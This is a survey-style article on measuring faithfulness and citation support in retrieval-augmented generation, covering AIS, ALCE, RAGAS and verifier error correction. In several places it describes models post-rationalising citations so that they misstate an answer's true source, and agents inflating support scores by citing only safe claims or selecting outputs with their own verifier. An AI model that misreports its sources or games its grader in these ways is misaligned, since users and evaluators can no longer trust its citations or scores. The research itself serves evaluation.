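# Attribution scores and factual accuracy as measures of faithfulness in retrieval-augmented explanations

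## Retrieval-augmented explanations and the two meanings of "faithful"

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents for a question, and a language model writes its answer with their text in its input. Developers use RAG to supply information missing from the model's training data and to let readers check answers against their sources. Many RAG systems produce what can be called a retrieval-augmented explanation, which is text in which the model gives grounds for an answer, usually citing the retrieved passages. Examples include search engines that reply in prose with numbered references and question-answering products for doctors.

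People who evaluate these explanations often ask whether they are "faithful", a word with two senses. In much of the work on retrieval, an explanation is faithful if the cited passages support its content. In interpretability research, which studies why models produce the outputs they do, an explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer. An explanation can have either property without the other.

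### From a question to a cited answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) combined a model's parametric memory, which is what it can state from its trained weights without reading a passage, with an index of Wikipedia passages stored as numerical vectors. A trained retriever searched the index for each question. On three question-answering tasks, the combination beat models that relied on their weights alone, and it also produced more specific and more factual text.

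For example, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), added the page title to the start of each chunk and indexed the chunks. For each question, a keyword-matching formula called BM25 fetched 30 chunks. A neural model then reordered them, and the top five went into the input of Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained for RAG. Command-R+ first predicts which documents are relevant, then predicts which ones it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes one with them.

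Both stores of information bear on every word of the output. Let $x$ be the question, $A = \{a_1, \dots, a_n\}$ the retrieved passages and $\theta$ the trained weights. The model draws each token $y_t$ from a distribution

$$P(y_t \mid x, A, y_{<t}; \theta),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The passages and the weights both enter at every step. When the model writes its own citations, a marker such as "[1]" comes out of the same distribution as the words around it, and nothing in the procedure forces the marker to point at the passage that shaped those words.

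### An example: the Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Suppose someone asks how the Tacoma Narrows Bridge came down. The bridge was real, a suspension bridge in Washington State that opened on 1 July 1940 and fell on 7 November of the same year. The two passages that the retriever returns are inventions for the sake of the example:

> Passage 1: The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in June 1940 and collapsed that November.
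>
> Passage 2: A wind of about 40 miles an hour drove the deck into resonance.

With these in its input, the model writes two sentences:

The bridge opened in June 1940 and collapsed that November [1]. Aeroelastic flutter tore the deck apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour [2].

A claim is the smallest statement in an explanation that a reader can check on its own. There are four here.

| Claim | Does the cited passage support it? | Is it true? |
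|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in June 1940 | Yes | No, it opened in July |
| The bridge collapsed in November 1940 | Yes | Yes |
| The wind was about 40 miles an hour | Yes | Yes |
| Aeroelastic flutter tore the deck apart | No | Yes |

In the last row, passage 2 gives resonance as the cause, but the model wrote flutter. Resonance occurs when an outside force pushes a structure in time with its natural rhythm. In flutter, the deck's movement changes the air forces on it, and those forces reinforce the movement, so a steady wind is enough.

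Neither column of the table shows where the model got its claims. The November date is in passage 1, but it also appears in many other texts about this famous collapse, so the model could well have it in its weights. Neither passage mentions flutter, so that claim probably came from parametric memory. Even then, passage 2 may have prompted the model to bring up the cause by mentioning the wind and the deck.

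### Citations written with the answer and citations added afterwards

Systems differ in when they add citations. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish Generation-Time Citation, which produces the answer and citations in one pass, from Post-hoc Citation, which adds or verifies citations after drafting. Across four datasets, they found a consistent trade-off between coverage (how much of the answer has a citation) and the correctness of the citations. Retrieval quality mattered most under both designs. These results help someone who wants correct citations, but they don't show how the model arrived at the text.

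The order of retrieval and writing matters a good deal to that question. In the simplest design that Wallat and colleagues describe, the model answers from the question alone and a later step looks for documents that agree with the answer. In a variant, the model reads retrieved documents first, but the citations still come from a separate search after the answer is complete. Wallat and colleagues regard both as unfaithful by design, because the citation does not reflect how the model reached its answer. RARR is a well-known system for adding evidence afterwards. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes it as taking the output of any text generator, finding sources for it and editing whatever they fail to support. Given the bridge answer, RARR might find an engineering article on flutter and attach it. The reader would gain a good reference, but the article would not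 have influenced the model's use of the word "flutter". If RARR also corrected June to July, the evidence would have influenced that one word.

Citations written along with the answer can be faithful in the process sense, but Wallat and colleagues stress that this isn't guaranteed. They chose Command-R+ because they expected writing citations with the answer to work better than the alternatives. However, Command-R+ drafts an answer without citations before it writes the cited version, so some of the wording may exist before the model chooses a source for it.

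"Post-hoc" is also used in another sense. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026), which trains a model to cite as it writes, uses the term for methods that trace sources by analysing the model's hidden states or attention patterns (internal numbers that the model computes while it reads and writes). This tracing requires a second stage of computation, whereas citing during generation takes a single pass but depends on the model following the citation format. Tracing and searching for agreeing documents both happen after the answer is written, but tracing examines the computation behind the answer, while the search examines only the text. Judging a citation therefore requires knowing what information was used to choose it, as well as when it was added.

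### Source-faithfulness and process-faithfulness

Separate names help keep the two senses distinct. Source-faithfulness means that the passages support what the explanation says. It is also called groundedness or citation correctness, and Wallat and colleagues note that some authors call it "answer faithfulness", which is how the two senses get confused. Process-faithfulness means that the explanation correctly reports what produced the answer.

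In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give a standard definition of the process sense, calling an interpretation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. In one of their examples, which is close to the cited answer, a separate component trained on human-written explanations generates a text to go with a model's decision. This training pushes the text towards what people would find plausible, but does not guarantee that it matches how the model decided.

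Jacovi and Goldberg insist on the distinction for a practical reason. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge relies on it as an account of how the model reached its prediction. Explanations that improve users' decisions can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights go with correct outputs, but the highlights would still misrepresent which words the model had relied on.

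From this they derive two rules for scoring explanations. A test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because a person who could recognise the model's reasoning on sight would not need the explanation. It also should not use gold labels (the answers that annotators have marked as correct), because they bring in what the model should have done, and wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. For example, the June date is false, but if the model took it from passage 1, then a citation to passage 1 accurately reports its origin.

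Source-faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which depends on who is reading. Whether passage 1 contains a November collapse is the same for every reader. In practice the two probably occur together, since readers find a citation convincing when it checks out. Part of the danger is that readers may then feel reassured about the model, even though the check only concerned the passages.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates a process and so loses information, and a determined critic can nearly always find a counterexample. They call the strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness, by model and task or by region of the input. This approach suits cited answers. The bridge explanation, for example, could be right about where the wind speed came from but wrong about the flutter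 claim, and a single judgment of the whole explanation would not show this.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

"Attribution" is similarly ambiguous. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, found that two research fields use the word for different techniques. In natural language processing, attributing an output means finding a source that supports it, which they call corroborative attribution. In research on training data, it means finding the source that helped produce the output, which they call contributive attribution.

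They fit both into one template. Let $z$ be a stretch of the output, read in the context of the question and the rest of the answer, and let $s$ be a candidate source. An evaluator $v(z, s)$ returns a number, and $s$ counts as an attribution for $z$ when the number reaches a chosen cutoff. Everything then depends on the evaluator. The corroborative evaluator is

$$v_{corr}(z,s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ corroborates } z,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

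Corroborating $z$ can mean that $s$ contains the same words, contains a valid paraphrase, or logically entails $z$. This definition does not refer to the model, so, as Worledge and colleagues point out, the same corroborative attributions would still apply if another model produced the same output.

The contributive evaluator, $v^{M}_{cont}(z,s)$, does include the model $M$ in its notation. It scores how important $s$ was to $M$, from 0 to 1, by comparing $M$ with a model trained without $s$. One version measures the change in the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the output. Another is based on whether the meaning of the output changes. Worledge and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to that answer if a model trained without it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the retrained model answers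 "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original.

Retrieved passages sit in the prompt, so testing their effect on the output doesn't require retraining the model. In an appendix, Worledge and colleagues propose asking what the model would have written if the source had not been in the prompt. For a passage $a_j$, this means comparing the output $M(x, A)$ with $M(x, A \setminus \{a_j\})$, the output with that passage removed. This removal test is a type of feature attribution, which Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) describe in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* as a family of methods for finding the parts of an input that most strongly affect the output. Here, the features are the retrieved passages.

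The two kinds of attribution can give opposite results for the same claim in the bridge answer. Passage 1 corroborates the November date whichever model writes it, but it may not have contributed, since a model with the date firmly in its weights might write "November" even without the passage. No passage corroborates the flutter claim, but passage 2 may have contributed to it, if the model would have stopped at the dates without a passage about the wind. Attribution scores are therefore also of two kinds. A support score counts how many claims or citations are backed by the text of the passages, and an influence score measures how much a passage changed the model's output.

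### What a faithful citation requires

Wallat and colleagues put corroboration and contribution into a single definition. Take a statement $s$ in the answer (the letter now stands for the model's words, no longer for a source), the claim $c$ that underlies it, and the set $A$ of documents that the model retrieved as context. The citation $(s, a_j)$ is faithful if three conditions hold:

- $a_j \in A$, so the cited document is one of those retrieved;
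- $a_j$ supports $c$;
- $a_j$ causally affected $c$.

The retrieval condition is the easiest to check. It excludes references that the model made up, though Wallat and colleagues found none of those in Command-R+'s answers, and articles that a later search turns up but that were never in the model's input. The support condition is the same as source-faithfulness. The causal condition, which earlier evaluations had mostly left out, requires that information flowed from the document into the claim.

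The distinction between statement and claim matters because models often attach citations to only a few words. In one example from the paper, the citation is attached to the single word "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Half of the spans that Command-R+ cited were about four tokens or shorter. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, stated the conditions for the statement itself. The published wording is better, because a document can contain the word "tallest" without supporting the claim about emperor penguins.

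Their example of a failure on the causal condition is a question about the capital of Germany. One document gives Berlin as the capital and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If a model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. The model can also produce "Berlin" from parametric memory and then cite a document that agrees, without having used that document to reach the answer. This is called post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and the same citation in both cases. If the model matches only on the word "Berlin", it may also cite the nightlife document. That citation fails on support too, which a reader can detect.

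The definition is stricter than process-faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues describe a case where the model uses a document and cites it, but the document does not contain the statement. That citation accurately reports what the model used, but it fails the definition because the document does not support the statement. They also concede that the definition is somewhat abstract and that no single test captures it. The causal condition is the hard part, because if passage 1 and the model's weights would each have produced "November" alone, it is unclear what it means for passage 1 to have affected the claim, and a removal test would show no change.

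For answers that come from the weights, Wallat and colleagues think a faithful model should omit the citation or list "model memory" as the source. This goes against the common practice of rewarding a system for citing as many of its statements as possible. In the bridge answer, a reader who has both passages can see that passage 2 doesn't support the flutter claim that cites it. "Model memory" might be the correct source, though only an experiment on the model could confirm that. The reader has no similar reason to doubt the citation for the November date, because the retrieved passage supports the date, but the citation would look the same if the model had never used that passage.

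## Scoring whether the cited passages support the explanation

A reader who has both passages can check the bridge answer in a minute. Developers who compare systems over thousands of answers automate that check. Their procedures differ in detail but share four steps:

1. Split the explanation into units, which can be claims, sentences or the whole text.
2. Pair each unit with passages, either the ones it cites or everything the retriever returned.
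3. Ask a verifier, the model that decides whether a text supports a claim, about each pair.
4. Average the verdicts.

Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the units and $P_i$ the passages paired with $u_i$. The verifier returns $\phi(P_i, u_i) = 1$ if it finds support and 0 if it does not, and the support score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(P_i, u_i).$$

Every step involves a choice that can change the score. The verifier also needs a definition of support, and much of the field takes one from instructions that a group at Google wrote for human annotators.

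### Attributable to Identified Sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines when a statement is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). In the simplest case, the system supplies a standalone proposition $s$, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when it was written, and $P$, a set of parts of some body of text. The statement is attributable to $P$ if a generic hearer would affirm "According to $P$, $s$" with a chosen level of confidence.

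The June date in the bridge answer passes this test because it is accurate to say that, according to passage 1, the bridge opened in June 1940, even though it actually opened in July. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded truth from the test and left source quality to other measures. The flutter claim fails because passage 2 gives resonance as the cause.

Many sentences cannot be understood without the text before them. "It collapsed that November", for example, does not identify the bridge or the year. For such sentences, the test applies to the explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but needs no earlier text, such as "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in November 1940". A sentence with no clear explicature, perhaps because a pronoun could refer to two things, fails regardless of the source. The annotators therefore first read the output without the source and reported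 whether they could interpret it. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. Hiding the source at first kept them strict, because people who can see it tend to fill in what the output left out.

An output fails if any part of it is unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues justified this rule for summaries by noting that two parts of a summary can each have support and still mislead when combined, for example if they put events in the wrong order. The rule makes the score coarse, so the bridge answer as a whole gets 0, the same as an answer with nothing right in it.

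Five annotators judged each example, and pairs of them agreed on the support question 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Two authors then rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, and alpha between them and the annotators was only 0.61 for news summaries and 0.54 for conversational answers. Most of the disagreements came from vague text. For instance, an answer might name John Adams where the document has only "adams", and the authors were less willing than the annotators to assume they were the same man.

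### An entailment model in place of the annotators

AutoAIS uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that a premise entails a hypothesis, to answer the question put to annotators. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) used TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters. The passage was the premise, the question and answer together were the hypothesis, and a probability of at least 0.5 counted as support.

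Bohnet and colleagues tested AutoAIS on systems that return a short answer with one Wikipedia paragraph, and had five people rate each system's output on 1,000 questions. Across systems, the automatic and human scores correlated at 0.96. The best system that retrieved before answering scored 66.3 with AutoAIS and 65.5 with the human raters. On individual questions, the correlation was much lower and varied between systems, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from individual scores. So AutoAIS can help a developer choose between two systems, but it is a poor basis for telling a user that a particular citation supports the answer.

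Even the averages can differ from human scores. One system in the same study answered from a large model's weights and then searched for a paragraph. It scored 41.9 with AutoAIS and 48.6 with the annotators. *RARR* (2022), the paper on the evidence-adding system described earlier, reports that the automatic version had a correlation of 0.74 with human scores but some tendency to pass sentences that lacked support.

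A newer entailment model does not necessarily match human judgments better. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) found that TRUE's yes-or-no outputs were closer to human judgments than those of its successor, TrueTeacher. For both models, averaging probabilities instead of yes-or-no outputs made the match significantly worse.

### Citation recall and citation precision

An explanation usually has several sentences, some with more than one citation. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) for such text in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, splits its sources into 100-word passages and allows at most three citations per statement (normally a sentence). ALCE also uses TRUE as its verifier.

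Let $s_1, \dots, s_m$ be the statements in an answer and $A_i$ the set of passages that $s_i$ cites. Citation recall is the share of statements that their own citations fully support:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i, \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_i \neq \varnothing \text{ and } \phi(A_i, s_i) = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The verifier reads the passages in $A_i$ joined into one text. A statement without a citation scores 0.

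Citation precision looks for citations that contribute nothing. A cited passage $a \in A_i$ is irrelevant if both

$$\phi(\{a\}, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(A_i \setminus \{a\}, s_i) = 1,$$

that is, if the passage cannot support the statement alone and the other citations can do so without it. A citation scores 1 if $r_i = 1$ and the passage is not irrelevant, and precision is the average over all citations. Suppose one passage gave only the bridge's opening date and another only the date of its collapse. Neither would support the full sentence alone, but removing either would leave a gap, so both citations would count as precise. Gao and colleagues also don't require the smallest possible set of citations, because writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

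In the bridge answer, passage 1 supports the first sentence, so that sentence has a recall of 1. The second sentence has a recall of 0 because passage 2 supports the wind speed but not the flutter. Citation recall for the whole answer is therefore 1 of 2. Precision is also 1 of 2, because a citation scores 0 when its sentence is not fully supported, even if the passage supports part of it.

ChatGPT with five passages had 73.6% recall and 72.5% precision on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. On ELI5, which has "why" and "how" questions from Reddit, it had 51.1% recall and 50.0% precision. Gao and colleagues had the model answer ASQA questions without any passages, then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. Recall was still 26.7%, although no passage could have influenced the text.

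A system can get near-perfect citation scores by copying a retrieved passage. When Gao and colleagues submitted the top retrieved passage as the answer, with a citation to itself, citation recall and precision were both 99.4%. ALCE also reports fluency and correctness to detect such copying. Copying the whole passage cut the fluency score from 66.6 to 20.8. Copying only its first two sentences preserved fluency but reduced the share of expected short answers found in the text from 40.4% to 18.9%.

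### The share of supported claims

A verdict on a whole sentence hides any support that part of the sentence has. *Ragas* (2023) scores smaller units. A language model first receives the question and answer, with an instruction to create one or more statements from each sentence. It then receives the retrieved context and decides whether the context supports each statement. The resulting score, which the paper calls faithfulness, is

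$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|},$$

where $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ the subset that the model judged supported. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) reproduces the prompts, the second of which asks for a brief explanation before each yes or no. Software then has to read the verdicts out of the model's reply. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes two ways to do so, either by searching the text for the labels or by forcing the model to fill in a fixed data format.

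With a perfect verifier, the bridge answer scores 3 of 4 on this measure. The table lists this score with the others, and the last column shows what the scores would be if the model had swapped the two citation numbers.

| Score | Unit | Text the verifier reads | Bridge answer | Citations swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | Claim | All retrieved passages | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| ALCE citation recall | Sentence | Passages that the sentence cites | 1/2 | 0/2 |
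| ALCE citation precision | Citation | Cited passages, together and apart | 1/2 | 0/2 |
| AIS | Whole answer | All cited passages | 0 | 0 |

The text, passages and verifier are the same in every row, so someone who reads that an explanation is "75% faithful" needs to know the unit. After the swap, a reader who followed the references would find neither sentence in the passage it cites. RAGAS faithfulness does not detect this because it does not score citations and ignores which passage the model attached to which sentence.

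Some tools score faithfulness by checking for contradictions rather than support. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used one such tool, DeepEval, which counts a claim as faithful if nothing in the context contradicts it. The retrieval systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902, but with no context at all the score rose to 0.978, since there was nothing to contradict. The paper rightly calls this an artifact. A finer set of labels avoids the problem. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes AttrScore, a fine-tuned language model whose labels for a citation include attributable, contradictory and extrapolatory, which means that the source has too little information to decide. A scorer that checks only for contradictions groups extrapolatory claims with attributable ones.

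### Explanations drawn from programming textbooks

Most of these benchmarks use answers to factual questions. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Sovrano and Bacchelli, 2026) studies longer explanations of the kind a student might ask for. It uses 90 popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, 30 each on Java, Python and the less common language Pharo, and gives six models access to an open textbook on each language. The retriever supplied up to ten chunks of about 150 tokens. The prompt told the model to combine the relevant chunks into an explanation and to cite a textbook page for every statement.

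Their measure, source adherence, scores support without using an entailment model. Software extracts clauses from the explanation, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. An embedding model turns each clause into a vector and compares it with clauses from the textbook. A clause counts as adherent if its similarity to a textbook clause exceeds 0.7, and the score is the share of adherent clauses.

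Without retrieval, the median adherence was 0%. With ordinary retrieval, it was 22.2% for GPT-4o, 23.6% for Mistral 7B, 29.3% for Mixtral 8x7B, 33.3% for both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, and 40% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The typical explanation had only two or three adherent clauses in 200 to 300 words. Much of the rest was background or examples that the models added from parametric memory. When asked how to read a file with a particular encoding in Pharo, GPT-4o recommended a component called UTF8TextConverter, which the Pharo textbook never mentions.

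Sovrano and Bacchelli reasoned that a good explanation also answers questions the student didn't ask, such as what a dependency is when the question concerns dependency injection. Ordinary retrieval finds passages only for the main question, so the model fills in the background itself. Their method, chain-of-illocution prompting, also retrieves passages for the background. A language model first writes a bank of questions that the textbook's paragraphs answer, over 40,000 for the Java book. For each student question, the system picks related questions from this bank, searches for chunks that answer them, keeps the five questions with the best support, and adds them and their chunks to the prompt.

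Adherence rose by an average of 34% relative to ordinary retrieval. Llama 3 8B improved most, from 33.3% to 54.5%, and GPT-3.5-turbo went from 40% to 51.9%. The gain for GPT-4o was not statistically significant, and Mixtral's was weak. In a study with 165 participants, people were not significantly less satisfied with the new explanations and did not find them significantly less relevant or correct.

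The comparison between prompting methods is more informative than the percentages. Two statements can have similar embeddings without one entailing the other, so "the bridge opened in July 1940" would probably count as a match for "the bridge opened in June 1940". A correct paraphrase can also fall below the 0.7 threshold. Sovrano and Bacchelli found that a threshold of 0.9 required identical wording, so almost nothing matched, while at thresholds well below two thirds a single shared subject or object was enough. The median of 0% without retrieval looks too low to reflect support alone. The models answered these questions correctly, and the questions were on topics in the books, so the books presumably support some of what the models wrote. The measure also accepts a match anywhere in the textbook, so it doesn't test the page references the prompt required.

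High adherence can also lead to wrong answers when the retriever misses relevant passages. The Pharo textbook has few references to an operator called `yourself`, and the retriever failed to find them. The smaller models, which kept closer to the retrieved chunks, gave the student the false answer that the operator doesn't exist. The larger ones mostly avoided this mistake by using information from their training.

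### Good scores on the wrong sources

A support score does not measure whether the system chose the right sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) measured how much the score can miss as a result. The study ran a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop as a research agent, a system that searches for sources and writes a cited report. Each of the 63 tasks used a recent paper's title and abstract as the research question, and the papers in its reference list, 17.7 on average, as the gold set of sources the agent should cite. In one condition the agent cited from whatever its retriever found, and in the other it received the gold papers.

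When the model was given the first 400 characters of each source, 44.6% of its cited claims were supported in the retrieved condition, compared with 36.7% in the gold condition. Yet in the retrieved condition, a third of the sources it cited were not in the gold set, and it cited only 40% of the gold papers. According to Chaganti, the gold papers led the model to make harder claims that 400 characters could not support, while the retrieved papers let it write about the text it had been given.

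To penalise bad selection, he multiplies the support score by the share of gold papers that the agent cites. With $C$ for the cited sources and $G$ for the gold set,

$$\text{trustworthy coverage} = \frac{n_{\text{supported}}}{n_{\text{claims}}} \times \frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

The second factor is also called citation recall, but it is unrelated to ALCE's measure of that name. The order reverses on this factor, with 0.225 for the gold condition and 0.179 for the retrieved one. With 1,500 characters per source, both conditions reached a support score of 0.58, so that score alone could not distinguish them. Trustworthy coverage was 0.328 with gold papers and 0.222 without them.

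"Wrong" here means absent from one paper's reference list, so some of the papers counted as wrong may have been good sources. The result doesn't depend much on the verifier's cutoff. When Chaganti varied it from 0.3 to 0.7, the gap between the conditions at 1,500 characters never exceeded 0.016. His support score leaves out uncited sentences, which made up more than half of the text in every run. An agent could raise such a score by citing only its safest claims, whereas ALCE's recall would count the uncited sentences as failures.

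### Partial support, irrelevant passages and claim splitting

The bridge example has so far assumed a perfect verifier, but real ones have trouble with passages that support only part of a statement. Suppose the first sentence of the bridge answer also cited a third passage that mentions only the November collapse. TRUE, which outputs only yes or no, would output no for this passage because it lacks the opening date. Passage 1 is sufficient without it, so ALCE would count the extra citation as irrelevant. ALCE's human annotators could choose "partially supports" and would have accepted the citation. This is one reason the verifier did worse on precision, where it agreed with the annotators on 77.6% of citations, than on recall, where it agreed on 85.1% of statements. The annotators judged only 66.1% of the citations it flagged as irrelevant to be so.

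How a metric treats such citations can affect the score more than which model wrote them. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's metric and a revised one. GPT-3.5-turbo's precision was 39.5% with ALCE's metric and 72.3% with the revised one, while its recall rose only from 23.7% to 26.1%.

Scorers can also favor a passage that is on a similar topic but belongs to another question. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) mixed the passages for a question with five from other questions, chosen because they shared the most words with the answer sentence, and checked which passage each scorer ranked highest. A scorer that counts shared words ranked a passage from another question highest for 22.5% of sentences, and one that compares embeddings did so for 6.6%. An entailment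 model, tested on a smaller sample, did so for 41.5%. Many of the sentences combined information from several passages, so no single passage entailed them, and the entailment model had little basis for ranking the passages. The labels record only which question a passage belonged to, so the figures measure confusion about relevance more than about support.

Splitting the text introduces errors before verification begins. A splitter that turns "collapsed that November" into "The bridge collapsed in November" has dropped the year. Splitting can also lose a relation between claims. "The bridge collapsed in November because it had opened in June" becomes two supported claims if the splitter drops "because". Cases like this led Rashkin and colleagues to judge whole outputs. The number of claims is also partly arbitrary. If the splitter separated the month of the collapse from the year, the bridge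 answer would have five claims, four of them supported, and its score would rise from 0.75 to 0.80 with no change to the text. Gao and colleagues used a language model for a related step, breaking reference answers into short claims. They checked 120 claims by hand and found 8 irrelevant or unfaithful to the original.

Errors also grow when a system uses the verifier that grades it to choose its own outputs. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On their ASQA sample, ALCE's score rose by 8.6 points (from 75.3% to 83.9%), but the human score rose by only 4.6 points (from 74.7% to 79.3%). Picking the highest score favours good answers, but also answers that the verifier has wrongly passed. Bohnet and colleagues saw the same effect when they used AutoAIS to choose passages, and they ask others to grade a system with a different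 verifier from the one it uses.

### Agreement between verifiers and people

Ding and colleagues tested eight automatic scorers on 1,610 pairs of answer sentences and evidence, drawn from four datasets with human labels. They report AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported pair above a random unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. A standard entailment model had the highest AUROC on AttributedQA, which has short claims, at 0.90, but only 0.53 on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings, did better on LFQA (0.91) than on AttributedQA (0.69).

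Long answers alone can't explain the collapse, because the entailment model was again the best scorer, at 0.80, on another set of long answers with short pieces of evidence. Long evidence may be the cause, but Ding and colleagues could not isolate its effect. MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents, scored more consistently, with 0.88 on AttributedQA and 0.85 on LFQA. On ExpertQA, none of the eight scorers got above 0.62. Choosing the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth gave an AUROC 0.172 lower, on average, than using the best scorer for the fourth. A developer therefore has to test a scorer on the kind of text it will grade.

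Language-model judges seem more consistent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the same four datasets, at about 100 times the cost, but gave no usable score for 15% of the sampled items. Smaller comparisons with human judgments are also fairly encouraging, and mostly report Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found 81.0% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.706 between its judge and its authors on 200 statements. *FACTUM* (2026) found a mean kappa of 0.68 on 100 judgments, nearly as high as the 0.71 between its two human assessors.

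Agreement between models is weaker evidence. In Ding and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 items and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83, but with the human labels at only about 0.47. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports a similar result for summaries, where two reasoning models agreed 89% of the time and human raters 73%. A smaller model trained on human judgments of such summaries beat both reasoning models. Large models probably agree because they rely on the same features of a text, so they also share mistakes.

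*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on 624 pairs of claim and citation and found no statistically distinguishable difference in how well they judged factual support. Because six language models supplied the reference labels, the result shows that a cheap judge can reproduce other models' verdicts, but not whether people would agree with them.

A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that each judge has its own threshold for support, and that averaging them still doesn't tie the result to a correct answer. Judges also have known biases. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) lists sensitivity to the order of the material and preferences for longer text and for their own output. That paper uses a rubric to narrow the judge's task and human review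 for calibration. Human labels also provide the error rates needed to correct a score.

### Correcting a score for verifier error

Let $\pi$ be the true share of supported statements and $q$ the share that the verifier passes. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the probability that it passes a supported statement. Specificity, $Sp$, is the probability that it rejects an unsupported one. The passes consist of supported statements that it recognised and unsupported ones that it let through:

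$$q = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi).$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

The published figures for ALCE's citation recall are enough to estimate both rates, if they all come from one sample. The verifier flagged 82.3% of the statements with insufficient citations, so $Sp \approx 0.82$. Of the statements it flagged, 84.2% did have insufficient citations, and 85.1% of all its judgments were correct. Together, these figures imply that about 450 of every 1,000 statements had insufficient citations. The verifier correctly flagged about 370 of those 450 and wrongly flagged about 70 of the other 550. It accepted the remaining 480 of the 550, so $Se \approx 0.87$.

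Suppose a new system gets an observed citation recall of 0.70. The corrected score is

$$\pi = \frac{0.70 + 0.82 - 1}{0.87 + 0.82 - 1} = \frac{0.52}{0.69} \approx 0.75.$$

With these error rates, a system with no support would still score 0.18, and a perfect one would score 0.87. A true difference of 10 points between two systems would appear as 7 points. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true score of 0.58, so the verifier scores systems below that level too high and those above it too low.

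The correction can mislead if the error rates come from somewhere else, as ALCE's own data show. On the sample of ASQA answers that people also rated, ChatGPT had an automatic score of 0.753. The formula raises this to 0.83, but the human score was 0.747, so the uncorrected score was much closer. For Vicuna-13B on ELI5, the automatic score was 0.136 and the human score was 0.134, but the formula gives −0.06, which is impossible. The rates of 0.87 and 0.82 appear to be averages over several systems and two datasets, and they evidently don't hold for each combination of system and dataset. It is safer to estimate the rates from a random sample of the system's own output that people have labeled.

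The correction also makes the score less certain. Dividing by 0.69 widens a margin of error of ±3 points to more than ±4, even before accounting for error in the two rates. For a verifier near chance, like the entailment model on LFQA, $Se + Sp$ is close to 1 at any cutoff, so the denominator is close to zero and the formula is useless. The formula also doesn't apply directly to ALCE's citation precision, because a single verdict there can combine three calls to the verifier.

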